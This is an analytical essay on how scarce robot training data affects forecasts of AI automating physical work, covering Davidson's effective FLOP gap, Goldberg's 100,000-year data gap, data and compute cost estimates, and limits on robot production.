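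Changing the hardware can make old data much less useful. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) describes a policy that inserted a pipe in 93 percent of trials on the arm used to collect its training data. On a second arm of the same make, it succeeded in 1 of 10 trials, apparently because of small differences in calibration and control. The researchers tried to repair such failures with 50 new demonstrations of the difficult steps, which took about 15 minutes to record.

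Data remains useful to some extent on a different robot if the gripper stays the same. Ohkawa and colleagues mounted one gripper design on three types of robot and controlled them all with policies trained on the same dataset, though success on individual tasks ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Shen and colleagues moved a pouch-opening policy to a different make of arm with the same gripper and camera, and it still succeeded in 68 percent of trials.

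Recordings made with simple hands give developers a reason to keep using those hands. A company with half a million hours of recordings from two-jawed grippers has no examples of three fingers working together. If it switched to a better hand, it could reuse what the recordings show about objects and the order of steps, but it would need new data for much of the finger control. The shortage of data for dexterous hands can last long after good hands become affordable.

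### Which tasks does hardware block?

Hardware isn't the main obstacle to success at picking up, pouring, tidying, folding, washing a dish or opening a pouch. People can do all of these by operating a robot, and policies now do many of them in at least some conditions. Hardware still makes the robot slow and can limit where it can reach. When Tao and colleagues locked their robot's torso joint, the average score on three household tasks fell from 100 to 47 percent.

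The hardware's role is less clear for using scissors and spray bottles and for turning objects in the fingers. Ordinary teleoperation often fails at these tasks, but existing hands have done them with better controls or trial-and-error training. The hardware makes these skills hard to demonstrate, so policies have few examples to learn from.

Strength and size do rule out some tasks for particular robots. *ImMimic* (2025) found that the thin fingertips of one gripper let objects slip, and that the large Allegro Hand struggled to lift a heavy hammer or hold a spatula firmly. An arm rated for 3 kilograms can't safely carry a 10-kilogram box, whatever policy controls it. A stronger arm could, but it would cost more and be more dangerous to people nearby.

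Ohkawa and colleagues' system still struggles with tight cable insertion and fragile materials, and they expect progress to require extra sensing as well as more carefully chosen data. More recordings from the same cameras, or a larger model trained on them, may bring little improvement on these tasks. Continuous factory work would wear out a hand with jointed fingers even if the policy were perfect.

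## What does the answer change in forecasts based on computing power?

Forecasts that measure AI progress in computing power work well when developers can find enough data to match the extra computation, but robot developers often can't. A forecast of when AI will automate physical work therefore also needs an estimate of how fast robot data will grow, and the best-known forecast based on computing power doesn't include one.

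Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The report was written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

### The effective FLOP gap

The framework measures progress in effective FLOP, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If developers in 2025 can get the same result as in 2020 with a tenth of the computation, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run at any time:

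effective FLOP = algorithm quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, as Davidson cautiously assumes, the same result would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms (its "effective FLOP"). Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10^32 effective FLOP to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10^36 to do all of them. The ratio of these two figures, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap.

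Davidson considers a gap as small as 10 or as large as 100 million plausible, because the evidence conflicts. The improvement from one language model to the next suggests about 100,000, while comparisons of brain size and ability suggest about 100. The gap could also be small if a company has to reorganise a job before AI can do half of it, because AI may then take over little of the work until it can do nearly all of it.

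The width of the gap largely determines how quickly automation spreads:

time = size of the gap / speed of crossing it

Davidson expects human investment alone to increase effective FLOP about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would take about eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap and about four to cross a 100-fold gap.

AI also speeds up the crossing by doing some of the research on chips and algorithms, which shortens Davidson's best guess to about five years. In 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median was about three years, and 80 percent of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

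### Does the framework include physical work?

The framework covers only cognitive tasks, but it defines them broadly. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of Davidson's work, includes any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. They don't include the physical labour, which AI could take over only with robots.

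A robot policy decides what to do from second to second. AI could give a human plumber a diagnosis and a plan through a headset, but it couldn't control the plumber's fingers that way. By this definition, AI will not have automated all cognitive tasks until it can also choose a plumber's hand movements. The endpoint of the forecast therefore depends on dexterous skill, although the model doesn't represent robots separately.

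The model treats machines as capital, which does a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra machines would raise world output only about sixfold.

The full report gives reasons why some tasks might need much more computation than others, and several apply to manipulation. A task may have few demonstrations, need a policy that transfers from simulation to reality, or require very high reliability. Training by trial and error can also use far more computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, had about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train.

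If robots need the kind of training DeepMind used for games to learn finger control, physical tasks could require much more compute than office work. But DeepMind could generate as many games as its computing power allowed, while robot developers can generate training data this way only for tasks that a simulator reproduces accurately.

Davidson lists the model's omission of data as a limitation. He suggests that a fuller version could use a "FLOP-data gap" that developers cross with more computation or with more and better data. For now, he lengthens the forecast by about 30 percent to allow for data gathering and other delays. That adjustment may be reasonable for office work, where much of the data already exists, but it has little basis for plumbing.

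### The same goal can need very different amounts of compute

The illustrative scaling law from the first section shows why the missing data matter. There, a policy had an excess error of 0.22, of which 0.02 came from the model's limited size and 0.20 from limited data. Both exponents were 0.3. Suppose the excess error must fall to 0.15 for the robot to do a job.

If the model stays the same size, the data term has to fall from 0.20 to 0.13:

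(0.20 / 0.13)^(1/0.3) ≈ 4.2

The developer needs 4.2 times as much data, and so 4.2 times as much computation to process it once. With the original data, the developer can't reach the goal with any amount of computation, because the data term alone is 0.20.

Changing the model's size as well gives the following requirements, all relative to the starting point.

| Data available | Model size needed | Computation needed |
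|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.6 times | No size is enough | No amount is enough |
| 3 times | 51 times | About 150 times |
| 3.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| 4.2 times | The same | 4.2 times |
| 5 times | 0.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 0.05 times | 0.5 times |

The same goal can take 150 times the original computation or only half of it, depending on the data. A forecast can therefore give a definite size for the compute gap in robotics only if it also specifies how much data developers will have. Davidson puts the gap at a factor of 10,000, which in effect assumes that developers can find enough data to use the computation well.

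The exact numbers depend on the made-up constants. Extra passes over the data, or a good simulator, would also make the limit less abrupt.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the robot data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large image-and-text model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings.

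If each token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. According to Potter, the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the 100,000-year estimate is about the right size even before counting images.

Goldberg points out that at the 2025 rate of collection, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up. This shows the size of the gap but isn't a forecast, since collection can speed up. In the abstract for a talk that November, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), Goldberg instead describes the gap as a factor of 100,000.

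The factor is already much smaller if recordings from handheld and wearable devices count. Generalist AI's 500,000 hours are about 57 years, which leaves a factor of around 1,750. Closing that gap would take about 11 more doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. Generalist AI's collection nearly doubled in the five months before April 2026, and at that pace the 11 doublings would take about five years. Davidson worried in 2023 that high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. At least one robot developer's data has since grown faster than that, though from a small base.

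Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years of recordings may be much too high a target. A robot model doesn't need to learn history or law from its recordings, and a pre-trained backbone can supply knowledge of language and objects. People become skilled with their hands in about 20 years, a five-thousandth of that time, although they start with what evolution has given them.

The estimate could also be too low. Unlike text, which remains useful when a developer changes the model, robot recordings lose some of their value when the developer changes the robot's hand. Tasks with tight tolerances, like Xu and colleagues' peg task, could require far more demonstrations than others.

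Extrapolating Xiaomi's results to a 99 percent success rate gives another estimate, close to a billion hours of data, or about 114,000 years. The match with Goldberg's figure is a coincidence, since his comes from the size of text datasets and this one from three results on household tasks. Neither estimate includes practice on the task itself, so the amount of data needed depends on whether a robot has to do any job immediately or can practise each one first.

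### Is data more expensive than compute?

Developers publish little about what they pay the people who record demonstrations, so a cost estimate has to assume a wage. At $20 an hour, labour is probably the largest cost. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist, puts the price of a kit with four robot arms at a bit over $30,000. If the kit lasts 6,000 hours of recording, it adds about $5 an hour.

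Potter believes that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful. If half is usable, each useful hour costs $50. Handheld recording doesn't require a robot and might cost about $20 an hour if nearly all of the data is usable and the devices are cheap.

The full version of Davidson's report gives a rental price of $1 an hour for an A100 chip that performs about 10^14 operations a second, so a dollar buys about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Newer chips probably do more per dollar, so the training costs below are likely too high for 2026.

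| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated recordings, typical leading developer | 10,000 hours | $500,000 |
| Handheld recordings, Generalist AI's scale | 500,000 hours | $10 million |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years, teleoperated | 877 million hours | $44 billion |
| Robot-specific training of NEO-VLA | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | $31,000 |
| Robot-specific training of GR00T-N1.5 | 10^23 FLOP | $280,000 |
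| Training of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.4 billion |

For a small robot model, collecting new data costs much more than the final training run. Training NEO-VLA comes to about $3 per hour of data, compared with $20 or $50 to record an hour. The difference shrinks as models grow. With the same training method, a 10.5-billion-parameter model would cost about $16 per hour of data to train, and a model with around 13 billion parameters would cost about $20, as much as handheld recording.

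Experiments can make computation cost more than data, even for a small model. *LAP*'s pre-training experiments used about 80 times as much computation as its final run. At that ratio, a project like NEO-VLA would spend about $2.4 million on computation, nearly five times the cost of 10,000 teleoperated hours. Figure also seems to expect computation to cost more, since it has paid people $15 million for video and committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

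So a policy can be limited by data even if its developer spends more on computation. To decide which to spend more on, the developer has to compare the gain from extra data or computation with its price. In Xiaomi's tests, doubling the data and doubling the model size had similar effects, so the cheaper option would have been the better choice.

Collecting Goldberg's full 100,000 years of data by teleoperation would cost $44 billion, about 30 times as much as training Grok 4. It would also take nearly 900,000 people working full-time for a year, if half of their recordings were usable. The largest AI companies could conceivably raise that much money, but they would be unlikely to spend it on teleoperation while robots, handheld devices and video can provide similar data for less.

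### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are useful enough to earn money. Developers would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, such as hand-written motion planning, to make the robots reliable before the policies are good enough on their own. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel" because the data improve the robots, which can then do more work.

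Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages, or about seven seconds of data per package. The robots still drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help remotely. Ambi also used the data to help its robots learn to stack packages.

But package data have limited variety. Lin, Hu and colleagues found that repeated demonstrations in the same setting soon stop helping, so data from millions of parcels in similar warehouses may not help a robot much in a kitchen. Goldberg expects developers to expand gradually from one task to similar ones, which is plausible but could be slow.

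A large fleet of general-purpose robots would collect data much faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of precision reducers limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. These gears turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong joint movement. Working eight hours a day, 500,000 robots would record 100,000 years of activity in about seven months. One year's production at the current rate, which works out to around 17,000 robots, would need about 18 years.

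The data shortage could end quickly once companies have good reasons to buy hundreds of thousands of robots, but they are unlikely to buy that many until the robots are fairly skilled.

### Could robots catch up quickly?

The compute overhang that Epoch AI describes is a reason to expect robots to catch up quickly once data and hardware improve, because developers wouldn't have to wait years for more computing power. Davidson's model assumes such a wait for the largest AI systems.

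This argument is sound as far as computation goes, but it doesn't imply a sudden jump in skill. If new recordings help as gradually as they did in the largest robot studies, skill would improve steadily.

The essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* also predicts that data will solve robotics, but only "eventually". It predicts that data collected by people will reach its limits, after which robots would have to learn mainly from their own attempts.

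A bolder forecast is that general-purpose AI will learn to operate robots once it can do all remote work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people already fly drones and perform surgery remotely. An AI that can replace every remote worker would need spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to learn new skills, and it could use these abilities to operate machines. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes the same claim.

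The LessWrong post also calculates how much physical skill an economy would need if it produced only more robots, chips and the industry that supports them. More than half of the tasks are unnecessary or could be done by remote workers. Another 6 percent involve operating vehicles and similar machines, and 8 percent involve inspecting or measuring things. Only 33 percent need movement and dexterity, and half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can redesign the process to suit the robots.

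According to the post, robots don't need human-like hands for most of this work. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, farm, weld and work in construction. At least for heavy work, this is a good reply to Brooks's claim that robots need a human sense of touch. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon be skilled enough to use such simple hands, because the people who use hooks control them with human brains.

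GPT-6 Astra's results support only part of the forecast. The model could control robots without robot-specific training, but it was poor at moving objects within the fingers. The post acknowledges that dexterous work needs a fast control system, and suggests that general-purpose AI could use specialised models for it. Those models would still need data on physical contact, unless the AI found a much more efficient way to learn.

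Some factory work is also hard for robots even when the movements are simple. Workers still route most electrical wiring for vehicles and machines by hand, because cables bend unpredictably and the layouts vary. Maintenance, which makes up 18 percent of the manual work, is even harder, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places.

### Factories and physical trials

Inference Magazine expects slower progress in robotics because developers have to test robots in the physical world. Automated researchers could test a better AI researcher entirely on a computer, but they would need real robots to check whether a new control method works. Simulation would reduce the number of physical trials but not eliminate them.

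Hardware research is even slower. Engineers are developing artificial muscles and flexible skins that sense force, and AI could suggest materials and designs for both. But simulation is a poor substitute for testing how a new skin holds up after a month of heavy use. Running 100 tests at once would give more results, but each would still take a month.

A reader commenting on the magazine's essay objects that human operators learn to use an unfamiliar robot in hours, and that a very capable AI should learn at least as fast. This argument supports forecasts of fast progress in jobs that people can already do by teleoperation, but not forecasts of full automation.

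Robot production is another constraint. Epoch AI finds that output can't grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Production across all robot types doubles about every three years, though growth varies widely between types.

### Can AI researchers remove these limits?

*The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could speed up physical production before good robots are available. AI systems would first tell human workers what to build and how, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. If cognitive work were fully automated, robot factories using current physical technology could build copies of themselves about once a year.

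Raising humanoid production from 17,000 to 100 million a year requires about 12.5 doublings. That would take under 13 years if production doubled every year and about 38 years if it doubled every three.

Human workers directed by an AI could also ease the data shortage. They could wear cameras and instrumented gloves, so building the factories would produce recordings of skilled physical work. The AI could choose which tasks to record next, instead of collecting whatever data is convenient. But each hour of data would still take an hour of human work.

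Davidson's model gives a reason why automated researchers might arrive before capable robots. Improving algorithms is almost entirely cognitive work, and the full report assumes that research will be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A shortage of robot data would do little to slow AI's work on algorithms. It would matter more for building chip factories and power plants, and most for jobs such as plumbing and machine repair.

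For those jobs, the three-year median could be much too short even if Davidson is right about office work. Automated researchers might cross the effective FLOP gap quickly and still have to wait for robots to collect data. They could shorten the wait by inventing methods that learn from fewer demonstrations, as people seem to. Davidson's framework would count that as algorithmic progress, but its forecast of such progress is based mainly on fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer.
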